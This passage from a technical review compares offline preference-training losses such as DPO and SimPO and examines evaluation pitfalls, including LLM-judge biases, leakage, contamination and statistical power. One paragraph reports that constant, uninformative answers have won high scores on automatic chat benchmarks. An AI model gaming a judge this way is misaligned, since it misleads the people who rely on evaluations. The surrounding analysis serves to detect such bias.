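Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity. Suppose a model gives the chosen answer a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1, so it already ranks the pair correctly by a margin of 2. A pairwise loss depends only on that margin, so it pushes the two scores in opposite directions with equal strength. With a loss of the DPO form, the strength of each push has fallen to 0.12 at this margin.

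ASFT wants the chosen score high and the rejected score low in absolute terms. The derivatives of its loss with respect to the two scores add up to

$$\sigma(r_w) - 1 + \sigma(r_l) = 0.95 - 1 + 0.73 = 0.68$$

A positive sum means that the loss would fall if both scores dropped together. Training therefore keeps adjusting the overall level of this prompt's scores even though their ranking is already right. A model with spare capacity can do this and still learn to rank the difficult pairs. A model with too little capacity won't correct those pairs under either kind of loss. Pointwise losses should therefore fall behind only on tasks that are moderately difficult for the model, which would explain why the gap appears at 8B and not at 3B or on TL;DR.

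A toy experiment by Gorbatovski and colleagues fits this account. When they varied the size of a small network, pairwise losses performed best at intermediate sizes, and the gap disappeared once the task became trivial. But it is easy to call a task's difficulty "middling" after seeing where the gap occurs. The idea would be more convincing if it were used to predict the outcome for a new model and dataset.

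### Tuning budgets and typical settings

The best score from a search depends partly on how many settings the researcher tried. Suppose all settings are equally good and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 5 settings will score 1.2 points too high on average, and the best of 24 about 1.9 points too high. Choosing settings on one set of prompts and reporting scores on another removes this bias.

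Gorbatovski and colleagues picked settings by the same AlpacaEval 2 score they report, and they tried more settings for some methods than for others. With Llama 3.1 8B, they list 36 combinations of $\beta$ and learning rate for NCA, 18 for DPO and only 7 for SimPO, whose learning rate they fixed. This imbalance makes their main result more credible, because they tried at least as many settings for each pointwise loss as for any pairwise one, and the pointwise losses still did worse.

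Giving each method the same number of tuning attempts isn't enough if the search ranges leave out the best settings. DPO's best $\beta$ was 0.003 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.005 for Mistral 7B, 0.01 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.05 for the summaries. A study that tried nothing below 0.01 would have missed two of these. Even this search may have been too narrow, because DPO and IPO did best on Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate tried.

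Most people who train a model can't run such searches, so a method's typical result may matter more to them than its best one. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured both for DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the answer's length. They trained Phi-3 Medium on SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety and helpfulness, then used a reward model to score its answers to prompts from HH-RLHF, which has similar aims but different authors.

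At their best settings, DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO performed similarly. SimPO's answers beat DPO's in 51% of direct comparisons and lost in 47.5%. Answers from SimPO and LN-DPO were also shorter than DPO's, by 23% and 16%. When Ahrabian and colleagues instead compared each method at the 75th percentile of its settings, DPO's share of wins against SimPO fell to 44%. Many of the DPO runs hardly improved on the fine-tuned model.

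Ahrabian and colleagues conclude that SimPO and LN-DPO are more robust, but the ranges they searched favour that result. They varied DPO's $\beta$ fifty-fold, from 0.01 to 0.5, but varied SimPO's only from 1.0 to 2.5, close to the values its creators recommend. A method tested over a wider range will usually have more bad runs. They did widen the ranges until results levelled off or became erratic, which partly answers this objection. For someone starting from published recommendations, SimPO's recommended values do seem safer than DPO's.

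*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) also found DPO and a length-normalised version close together, within 1.6 points on three models. It used the first AlpacaEval, where the two Instruct models score above 90%, leaving little room for the methods to differ. The effect of adding a fine-tuning term to DPO was much less predictable. The win rate of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rose from 91.7% to 93.5%, but that of a fine-tuned OLMo 7B fell from 79.6% to 66.5%. Testing only one of these models would have led to a firm but misleading conclusion about the extra term.

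The score used to choose the settings also matters, because choosing by win rate alone can hide weaker results on other tests. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, DPO had its highest win rate at $\beta = 0.01$, but at that setting it scored about 1.5% lower than the paper's own method on general ability tests.

### Model size and task

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested far more losses than the other studies covered here, with a fraction of the compute. Li's framework changes only the loss between methods. He used it to train Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of four sizes on pairs drawn from the models' own attempts at GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The main test was accuracy on new GSM8K problems.

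DPO and 19 alternatives were each trained at 1.5B parameters with five random seeds. DPO averaged 49.8%. Only SimPO differed significantly from it, scoring lower at 38.2%.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
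| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |

SimPO ranks worst at the three smaller model sizes and best at 7B. Li concludes that rankings from small models don't predict those of larger ones. That may well be true, but SimPO is poor evidence for it, because Li ran SimPO with settings far from those its creators recommended.

Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5 with a margin $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5, but Li used $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. In the SimPO loss, the probability assigned to the chosen answer being preferred exceeds one half only when that answer leads by more than $\gamma/\beta$ in log-likelihood per token. That lead is 0.5 with $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, but 5 with Li's settings, which require the chosen answer's tokens to be about 150 times as likely as the rejected one's on average.

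With such a target, training also pushes almost as hard on pairs that the model ranks well as on those it gets wrong. As the lead grows from 0 to 1, the weight on a pair falls from 0.73 to 0.27 with the recommended values, but only from 0.62 to 0.60 with Li's. Li says that the 20-loss comparison used each method's published defaults, but it didn't for SimPO.

SimPO's win at 7B is also questionable because it depends on the scoring rule. The scores above count an answer only if it follows the expected format. Li also reports a flexible score, which accepts a number in other formats. By that score, DPO leads with 85.0%, followed by IPO with 83.1%, KTO with 82.5%, SimPO with 81.0% and fine-tuning with 80.3%. SimPO's flexible score is lower than its strict score, which is odd because the flexible rule should accept more answers. Perhaps the model kept writing after its answer and the flexible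 rule used a later number.

Format matters even more at 3B. The starting model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the flexible one. The flexible score fell to 44.3% after fine-tuning and 42.9% after DPO. Training appears to help under the strict rule, but it made the models worse at producing the right number.

The 7B runs also differ from most of the others in using LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small additional matrices. Li used it because full training of a 7B model didn't fit on his hardware. LoRA and full training gave similar results at 3B, so LoRA probably doesn't explain the reversal, but nobody has checked at 7B. A software bug also made supposedly different seeds produce identical runs. Li fixed it and ran new experiments at 1.5B and 3B, but not at 7B, so SimPO's two-point lead over DPO at 7B comes from effectively one run of each.

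The lack of a significant winner among the 20 losses is also weaker evidence than it may seem. ORPO averaged 4.1 points more than DPO but missed the strict significance threshold that Li used to account for the many comparisons. A loss whose results varied as much as DPO's would have needed a lead of about 6 points to meet it. The experiment therefore makes very large gains over DPO unlikely, at least at these settings, but does not rule out moderate ones.

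Li's other main finding is that the gap between methods depends on the task. Five training methods at 1.5B differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.54 points on MATH, a set of competition problems. The 19.3-point gap is between SimPO and an online reinforcement learning method that scored 58.0%. The offline preference methods in that group differed by up to 12.5 points, nearly all of it due to SimPO. On general reasoning tests, every trained model scored within 0.3 points of the starting model. The simplest explanation is that training on school mathematics hardly changed performance on other tasks, so the choice of loss made little difference there. Finding out which loss is best for competition mathematics would require training on competition mathematics.

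In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) gave 17 algorithms equal search grids, with three values for each of three settings. They trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models on two tasks and had a 7B model compare the answers with those of the fine-tuned starting model. On TL;DR summaries, IPO and DPO each won 69% of comparisons. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, DPO again won 69% but IPO won only 51%, a difference that testing on summaries alone would have missed.

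The study provides less evidence about offline training than its list of algorithms suggests, because its version of DPO collects new preferences during training. Spangher and colleagues also put the accuracy of the study's judge at only 70%. If the judge's errors were random, even a model that always wrote the better answer could win only about 70% of comparisons, yet GRPO, an online method, won 75% on the summaries. Some of the errors must therefore favour particular methods. One possible explanation is that the judge shares a bias with the Gemma reward model used in training.

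### How much the data matter

The labels on the pairs can change the result more than the choice among good losses. *AlphaDPO* reports that DPO scores 40.2% with Llama 3 8B Instruct in the standard setting and 51.9% in the v0.2 setting. The likely reason is a better reward model for choosing the pairs, since Meng and colleagues report that replacing PairRM with the stronger ArmoRM improved their results significantly. If so, new labels added almost 12 points without any change to the loss, while the four pairwise losses in the shared pipeline differed by 1.5 points.

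Melikidze and colleagues' comparison of ways to select answer pairs suggests the same conclusion. With the same DPO loss, gains on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 2 to 32 points. Neither result comes from an experiment that tested several losses on each of several datasets, so the relative sizes are only a rough guide.

Changing the training data doesn't always help. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Selective DPO, which drops the most difficult pairs, raised DPO's raw win rate on Llama 3 8B from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-controlled win rate fell from 9.4% to 8.9%. Most of the apparent gain probably came from longer responses.

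The amount of fine-tuning data can also change which loss looks best. Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated their 8B comparison with between 1% and 100% of UltraChat. Between 5% and 10% of it was enough to reach at least 95% of the full score. With less than that, DPO and IPO did better than the rest, and at 3% even ASFT beat ORPO and SimPO. They reused the settings that had worked best with all the data, so tuning may explain part of the difference.

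### Minimum controls for a fair comparison

A comparison of losses should meet at least these conditions:

- Every method starts from the same checkpoint and trains on the same pairs, and the paper reports the score of that checkpoint.
- The researchers train the competing methods themselves instead of copying scores.
- Each method gets the same number of settings, spread around the values that its creators recommend. If the best value lies at the edge of the range, the search continues.
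- The researchers choose settings on prompts that don't appear in the final test.
- The paper reports a typical result for each method as well as the best one, for example the median over all settings.
- All answers go through the same chat template, decoding settings, judge and software version, with the same baseline answers.
- The comparison covers at least two starting models and two kinds of task, one of them with checkable answers, and repeats the best settings with several seeds.

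It also helps to include a model that only received more fine-tuning on the chosen answers. In Li's study, plain fine-tuning beat every offline preference loss in the core comparison at 1.5B. But fine-tuning used GSM8K's official solutions, while the preference losses used the model's own attempts, so the difference in data may explain its advantage.

These controls require a lot of compute. A run in Gorbatovski and colleagues' study took three to six hours on eight GPUs. Testing four methods with 12 settings each on two starting models would take 96 such runs, or about 100 to 190 GPU-days, before any repeats. Their full study used 651 GPU-days, and Ahrabian and colleagues used about 3,600 for three methods on one model. A group with less compute can compare fewer methods, since comparing DPO with one strong competitor, both properly tuned, is more informative than comparing ten methods at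 their default settings.

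## Finding judge bias and data leakage

Even if every method gets the same data, tuning and evaluation settings, the judge or the test prompts may favour one method. Adding prompts doesn't remove this bias, because it reduces only random error. If a judge's bias toward long answers adds 4 points to a method's win rate on 805 prompts, it will also add about 4 points on 8,050.

Judge bias distorts a comparison mainly when it affects some methods more than others. Preference training changes the length and formatting of answers, and how closely they resemble the writing of the model that labelled the data. Some losses can cause larger changes than others, and a biased judge then scores the methods differently because of them.

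### Length

Chosen answers tend to be longer, so a model can learn to write longer answers without improving their quality. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured this for PPO, before most offline methods existed. They trained Llama 7B models on three datasets and compared rewards before and after training among answers of similar length. On WebGPT, a set of questions that need long answers, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the reward gain remained when length was held constant. The figure was 27% for a set of synthetic dialogues and 53% for technical questions from Stack Exchange.

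They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. The resulting models beat the fine-tuned starting model in 56%, 64% and 59% of comparisons on the three datasets, almost the same as ordinary PPO (58%, 63% and 58%). The judge wasn't simply favoring longer answers, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced even longer ones but won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on the dialogues. Training for length must have changed something else too, perhaps by making the answers more descriptive.

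DPO has the same tendency. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found large increases in answer length across various settings on two human-labeled datasets. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* argues, with a proof, that the loss is part of the cause. An answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so a longer answer gives training more terms to adjust when widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers. The paper's corrected loss shortened answers by 10–40% and improved scores.

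Recent studies disagree about how much length still affects judges' verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench answers and found almost no correlation between the length difference and the verdict, about 0.01 at most. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but meant to be no better. The bias score, which is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both judges had correlations below 0.003 in the larger study. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.04 and −0.12, which are too close to zero to mean much with 50 pairs.

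Soumik's test is more useful here because it holds the content roughly constant. The near-zero correlations are also a little suspicious. If people's preferred answers on MT-Bench tend to be longer, as in most preference datasets, any judge that often agrees with people should show some correlation. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising from their single judging prompt. A third study, *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), compared eight judges' ratings of chat models with people's. For three judges, errors were correlated with answer length even after accounting for how highly people rated each model.

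AlpacaEval 2's length control removes only part of the effect of answer length. In Dubois and colleagues' test with concise and detailed answers, it cut the relative spread of each model's scores from 25% to 10%. Some of the remaining spread may reflect real differences in answer quality. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes an earlier analysis in which longer answers won mostly because they contained more information. That analysis led to AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval that compares each answer with a baseline answer of similar length.

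An evaluator can run a rougher version of this check on existing verdicts by recomputing the win rate on prompts where the two answers have similar lengths. Ayyagari kept only AlpacaEval answers within 25% of the baseline's length, and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model still beat a 235-billion-parameter one. That result was surprising, and length had been an obvious possible explanation because the smaller model wrote longer answers.

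For comparing two preference methods, matching their answers to each other by length works better than matching each to the baseline, because two answers can both be within 25% of the baseline's length while one is two-thirds longer than the other. *reWordBench* (2025) matched two models' answers to within 3 tokens, which left 100 to 250 pairs per setting. In three settings, the new method won 58%, 57% and 52% of these pairs. With so few pairs, the 52% could easily be chance. Matching also favours prompts with short, standard answers, so a lead that disappears on the matched prompts isn't always a length effect.

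Human labels allow a more direct measure of length bias, which *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) applies to judges of answers about images. The measure is the judge's accuracy on pairs where people prefer the longer answer minus its accuracy on pairs where they prefer the shorter one. If these accuracies are 85% and 65%, the length bias is 20 points.

### Style against substance

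Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, had Arena-Hard judges rate answers on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness as well as overall. Across the models tested, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness, averaged over four judges. This is weaker evidence of style bias than it looks, because the same judge gave all the ratings, and other qualities that raised an answer's overall score may also have raised its style score.

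Their second experiment is more convincing because they changed the answers. They altered one important fact in each of the best-scoring model's answers, which lowered the model's score by 13%. Rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone, with instructions to keep the facts, lowered it by 96%, and compressing them as far as possible lowered it by 63%.

GPT-4o-mini judged these edited answers and may have missed many of the errors. In tests by Norman and colleagues, it picked the correct answer in 68% of JudgeBench's decided pairs, compared with 96% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A current judge would probably penalize factual errors more, but many published scores for offline methods come from older judges.

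Feuer and colleagues also built SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, all with known answers. They used it on Llama 3 8B models before and after DPO on UltraFeedback:

| Fine-tuning data | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
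| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

DPO more than doubled two of the Arena-Hard scores, while world knowledge fell slightly each time. The changes in instruction following are within the margin of error. A model's score from the judge can therefore rise a lot with almost no gain on the other tests. The judge may still have been right to prefer the DPO models' answers, since a model can explain things better while knowing slightly less.

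Soumik later separated formatting from content more cleanly by giving judges pairs with the same content in Markdown and in plain prose, in balanced order. On the same scale as before, the preference for Markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B, but only +0.10 for GPT-4o. Four of the five judges chose Markdown 73–97% of the time, compared with an average of 57% for two people, who looked at only 30 of the pairs.

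To check for this bias, an evaluator can strip the Markdown from both methods' answers, except for code blocks, and have the same judge compare them again. If one method's lead shrinks a lot, formatting accounted for much of it. A quick test of whether the judge detects factual errors is to plant one in each of 50 good answers. A better judging procedure can also help. When Soumik combined a scoring rubric, step-by-step reasoning and both answer orders, Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with MT-Bench's human labels rose by 7.5 points to 71.0%.

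*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that constant, uninformative answers have reached high win rates on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. A high score therefore does not prove that a model answered the questions. The benchmarks' agreement with human rankings of ordinary chat models is little evidence that they score very different answers correctly. Tuning a method against the same judge for long enough could accidentally push a model towards such answers. Reading a random sample of answers would catch the extreme cases.

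### Answer order

Some judges favour answers in a particular position. Norman and colleagues had each pair judged in both orders and measured how far the share of verdicts for the answer shown first was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Soumik found at most 4 points for five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, but used pairs of identical answers. A judge can easily call those a tie, so position probably has more influence when the answers differ and the choice is hard.

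Repeating the evaluation doesn't reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B gave almost perfectly consistent verdicts on repeated comparisons because it made the same mistake each time.

Randomising the order, as AlpacaEval does, stops the bias from favouring one side but also shrinks real differences. Suppose a judge picks the first answer on a quarter of the prompts regardless of content, a bias of 12.5 points. With random order, the tested model wins half of those prompts by chance. A model that would win 70% of comparisons under an unbiased judge then scores 65%, and one that would win 60% scores 57.5%, so a 10-point gap becomes 7.5.

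Judging both orders has the same effect on average, but it also shows how often the verdict flips. The flip rate depends on the prompts. For Llama 3.3 70B, it was 8% on MT-Bench and 25% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions. Evaluators should therefore measure the flip rate on the benchmark they are using.

### Judges that favour their own family

A strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are good, so measuring self-preference requires an outside standard. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses human ratings as that standard in a regression that estimates how much a judge overrates its own answers. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers and also favoured other models from their own families. Controlling for length hardly changed these estimates. The Llama judges underrated their own answers on faithfulness.

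Comparisons of offline methods avoid part of this problem because the methods usually all start from the same Llama or Mistral model. But AlpacaEval 2's original judge, GPT-4 Turbo, also wrote the baseline answers. If it favours its own writing, this bias lowers every tested model's win rate, but lowers it less for methods that make a model write more like GPT-4.

### Preference leakage

A judge's taste can also enter the tested model through its training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then fine-tuned a separate "student" model on each set of answers. The same three models judged the students against each other. Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$. Their leakage score for a pair of models simplifies to

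$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-W_{ij}}{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}+\frac{W_{jj}-W_{ji}}{W_{jj}+W_{ji}}\right)$$

If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%, the score is 20%. For students based on Mistral 7B, the average over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. A score near zero doesn't rule out bias, because two judges with the same preferences would also score near zero.

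Scores were higher when the judge was more closely related to the student's teacher. When GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the score was 8.9%. With older judges from the same companies, it was 2.8%.

The most relevant result for offline preference methods comes from a version of the experiment in which the students learned from labels. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the student on text written by people, had GPT-4o and Gemini label pairs of answers to UltraFeedback prompts, and trained with DPO on each set of labels. The score dropped to an average of 5.2% (2.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.7% on Arena-Hard). They attribute the drop to the pairwise loss, but the change in data could also explain it, because a label reveals only one bit about a model's preferences and much less of its style than a written answer does.

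This set-up resembles the usual one for offline methods, in which GPT-4 labels the UltraFeedback pairs and GPT-4 Turbo judges the results. In an even contest without ties, leakage scores of 2.7% and 7.7% would raise a win rate from 50% to about 51% and 54%, respectively. A bias of 1 to 4 points is small compared with the total gain from DPO, but not compared with the 1.5-point spread among the four pairwise losses in the shared pipeline. The estimate is rough because GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo are related but not identical, and because the benchmark's baseline is much stronger than another student model.

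When all the losses train on the same GPT-4 labels, most of the leakage should cancel. It won't cancel completely if one loss fits the labels more closely than another, and Li and colleagues tested only one preference loss, DPO. Comparisons between datasets are at greater risk, because a dataset with GPT-4 labels has an unfair advantage over one with human labels if the judge is a GPT-4 model.

Leakage is hard to spot by reading answers. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' writing, but a small classifier trained to identify which student wrote an answer was 82% accurate. Rewriting the answers to remove their stylistic habits roughly halved the score for GPT-4o and Gemini, from 17.5% to 9.0%. To check for leakage in practice, one can rescore both methods with a judge from a model family that wrote none of the training answers or labels. If the gap between the methods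 changes by much more than two unrelated judges normally disagree, leakage is a likely cause.

### Overlap between training and test data

Test prompts can also end up in the training data. The best-documented case for preference data is Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, whose first version contained text matching 673 RewardBench prompts. According to *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Nathan Lambert pointed out the overlap after a reward model trained on the dataset topped the RewardBench leaderboard.

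Most of the contamination came from Magpie Ultra, a set of synthetic prompts and answers. According to *Skywork-Reward* (2024), the RewardBench team suspects that Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, which generated Magpie Ultra, had been trained on some of the benchmark's prompts and reproduced them. If so, a developer can contaminate a dataset without copying from the test.

The Skywork team removed the affected Magpie Ultra pairs, leaving about 77,000, and retrained the reward models, which then scored higher. This suggests that the overlap hadn't inflated the original scores much, perhaps because a matching prompt helps little without matching answers and labels. But the removed pairs may also have been low-quality, and the cleaned version still has matches with 460 RewardBench prompts, so the comparison doesn't show how much overlap helps.

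UltraFeedback has a similar problem because its prompts include some from TruthfulQA, which many papers use as a test. A model trained on UltraFeedback may score higher on TruthfulQA partly because some of the test questions were in its training data, unless the researchers removed them first.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) checked 12,999 training prompts for overlap with five benchmarks, including IFEval and Arena-Hard v2.0. It removed any prompt that matched a test prompt exactly after normalisation, or that shared both a run of words and a specific detail with one, such as a quoted title or a named person. Requiring the specific detail prevents stock phrases from triggering false alarms. The check removed 27 prompts, all of which matched one of two writing benchmarks. A search like this misses paraphrases and translations. If it finds matches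 after training, the evaluator can score the overlapping prompts separately to see whether a method's lead depends on them.

### Correcting a win rate for judge error

If people have labelled some of the comparisons, an evaluator can estimate how often the judge is wrong and correct the score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula from 1978 that researchers first used for imperfect diagnostic tests. Let $\theta$ be the true win rate, $q_1$ the share of true wins that the judge recognises and $q_0$ the share of true losses that it recognises. The measured win rate $p$ counts the recognised wins and the losses that the judge mistakes for wins:

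$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Suppose the judge recognises 90% of true wins and 70% of true losses, and measures a win rate of 54%. The true rate is $(0.54+0.70-1)/(0.70+0.90-1) = 0.24/0.60$, or 40%. The model appears to beat the baseline but loses most comparisons. With these error rates, the judge overstates every true win rate below 75% and understates every one above it. It also shrinks the gap between two models by a factor of 0.6, so a true 5-point lead is measured as 3 points.

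The correction adds uncertainty because the error rates are estimates. With 805 test prompts and human labels for 100 true wins and 100 true losses, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±11 points around the 40%. Ten times as many test prompts would narrow it only to about ±10, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human-labelled sample.

The human-labelled sample can have a different share of wins from the benchmark, but the judge's error rates have to be the same. This is where the correction fails for many comparisons of preference methods. Suppose methods A and B both have a true win rate of 40%, but B writes longer, more neatly formatted answers that the judge is readier to accept:

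| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| True win rate | 40% | 40% |
| True wins recognised | 90% | 95% |
| True losses recognised | 70% | 60% |
| Measured win rate | 54% | 62% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 40% | 53% |

The correction made the comparison worse. It increased B's false lead from 8 points to 13, because dividing by 0.6 enlarges any bias the formula doesn't account for.

A judge's error rates differ depending on which model wrote the answer. Li and colleagues collected human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT outputs, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, and had GPT-4 judge them. GPT-4's rate of wrongly choosing the related model's answer was 17.8 points higher than its rate of wrongly rejecting it. Telling GPT-4 about the problem didn't help, but adjusting its scores with a separate set of labelled examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

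Evaluators can fix this by estimating the error rates separately for each method, using human labels on that method's answers. With 200 labels per method, the uncertainty in the difference between the two corrected win rates would be about ±16 points, which is far too large to separate two good losses. An evaluator who can collect that many labels may learn more by having people compare the two methods' answers directly.

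## Deciding whether a difference between methods is larger than the noise

Even with an unbiased judge and equal tuning, chance can easily put two equally good methods 2 or 3 points apart on AlpacaEval 2. That is more than the 1.5 points that separated the four pairwise losses in Gorbatovski and colleagues' pipeline.

### Four sources of random variation

A benchmark has a limited number of prompts, and another set of the same kind might suit one method slightly better. The judge may give a different verdict if it is run again on the same two answers. A model that samples its answers will write different ones on a second run. Training is also random. The seed, a number that starts a program's random number generator, usually determines the order of the training pairs, so two runs with identical settings but different seeds produce slightly different models.

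AlpacaEval 2 reports a standard error with each raw win rate, calculated from the spread of the verdicts in a single evaluation. Let $q_i$ be the chance that the model wins on prompt $i$ if it writes a new answer and the judge gives a new verdict. If every verdict is a plain win or loss, the standard error over $n$ prompts satisfies

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\Big[\text{variance of } q_i \;+\; \text{average of } q_i(1-q_i)\Big] = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

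where $p$ is the overall win rate. The first term in the brackets comes from differences between prompts, and the second from the randomness of answering and judging. The reported error therefore covers the first three sources together. It leaves out the training seed, because all the verdicts are about the same trained model.

### The standard error of a win rate

For a model that wins on 25% of AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts, the formula gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75/805}$, or about 1.5 points. If two such models had independent errors, the standard error of their difference would be $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 2.2 points. The models would have to differ by 1.96 of these standard errors, or about 4.2 points, to reach the usual 5% significance level.

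The table gives the same calculation for other win rates and for the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard.

| Win rate | Standard error, 805 prompts | Difference needed | Standard error, 500 prompts | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 2.9 points | 1.3 points | 3.7 points |
| 25% | 1.5 points | 4.2 points | 1.9 points | 5.4 points |
| 50% | 1.8 points | 4.9 points | 2.2 points | 6.2 points |

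When the judge gives probabilities instead of plain wins and losses, the verdicts vary less, so the true error is somewhat smaller. The length-controlled win rate comes from a regression, so its error needs a different method. A researcher can use the bootstrap, which works for almost any score. The researcher draws 805 prompts from the original ones, with repeats allowed, refits the regression and records the result. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the rate would vary with other prompts.

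### Comparing the methods prompt by prompt

The 4.2-point threshold is usually too strict because both methods answer the same prompts. A prompt that is easy for one method tends to be easy for the other, so the two scores rise and fall together. A paired comparison accounts for this by using the difference between the two scores on each prompt.

Suppose method A beats the baseline on 229 prompts and method B on 201, or 28.4% and 25.0%.

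| | B wins | B loses |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 149 | 80 |
| A loses | 52 | 524 |

The 673 prompts on which both methods win or both lose contribute nothing to the difference. Only the other 132 matter, and A wins 80 of them. With $b$ and $c$ as the numbers of prompts that only A or only B wins, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

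The standard error of the paired difference is 1.4 points, compared with 2.2 if the errors were independent. A's lead of 3.5 points has a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 6.3. With independent errors, the interval would be −0.8 to 7.8, which includes zero. Pairing makes the difference statistically significant without collecting more verdicts.

Pairing multiplies the threshold by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two methods' verdicts. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the threshold from 4.2 points to 3.0, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces it to 1.9. Two models trained with different losses from the same checkpoint on the same preference pairs should have fairly similar strengths and weaknesses, so pairing is especially useful for comparing them.

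This calculation requires the verdict on each prompt, which published tables rarely include. Readers often check whether two confidence intervals overlap instead, but Ayyagari warns that this overstates the number of ties between models because it ignores the correlation. Checking whether each interval includes 50% only compares each model with the baseline, not with the other model.

### Power and the number of judgments

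A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. If the true difference is exactly at the significance threshold, the power is only about 50%, because the measured difference falls below the threshold half the time. For 80% power, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or about 4 points with the paired standard error of 1.4 points.

If method A is truly better by 2 points, the paired test would detect the difference only about 29% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,200 prompts, four times as many as AlpacaEval 2 has. A measured lead must reach 2.8 points to be significant, so every significant result in A's favour would overstate its 2-point advantage.

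Human judgments have the same limits and cost more. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, considers people who choose between two models' answers directly. If $\delta$ is the distance of the true win rate from 50%, detecting a difference with 90% power at the 5% level takes about

$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

judgments, leaving out ties. Halving the difference quadruples the number.

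| True win rate | Judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 263 |
| 56% | 731 |
| 55% | 1,052 |
| 52% | 6,575 |
| 51% | 26,300 |

Differences between good preference methods can be small enough to require the larger sample sizes in this table. In Ahrabian and colleagues' direct comparisons, SimPO won 51.8% of the non-tied comparisons with DPO. Detecting a preference that slight would take about 8,300 human judgments.

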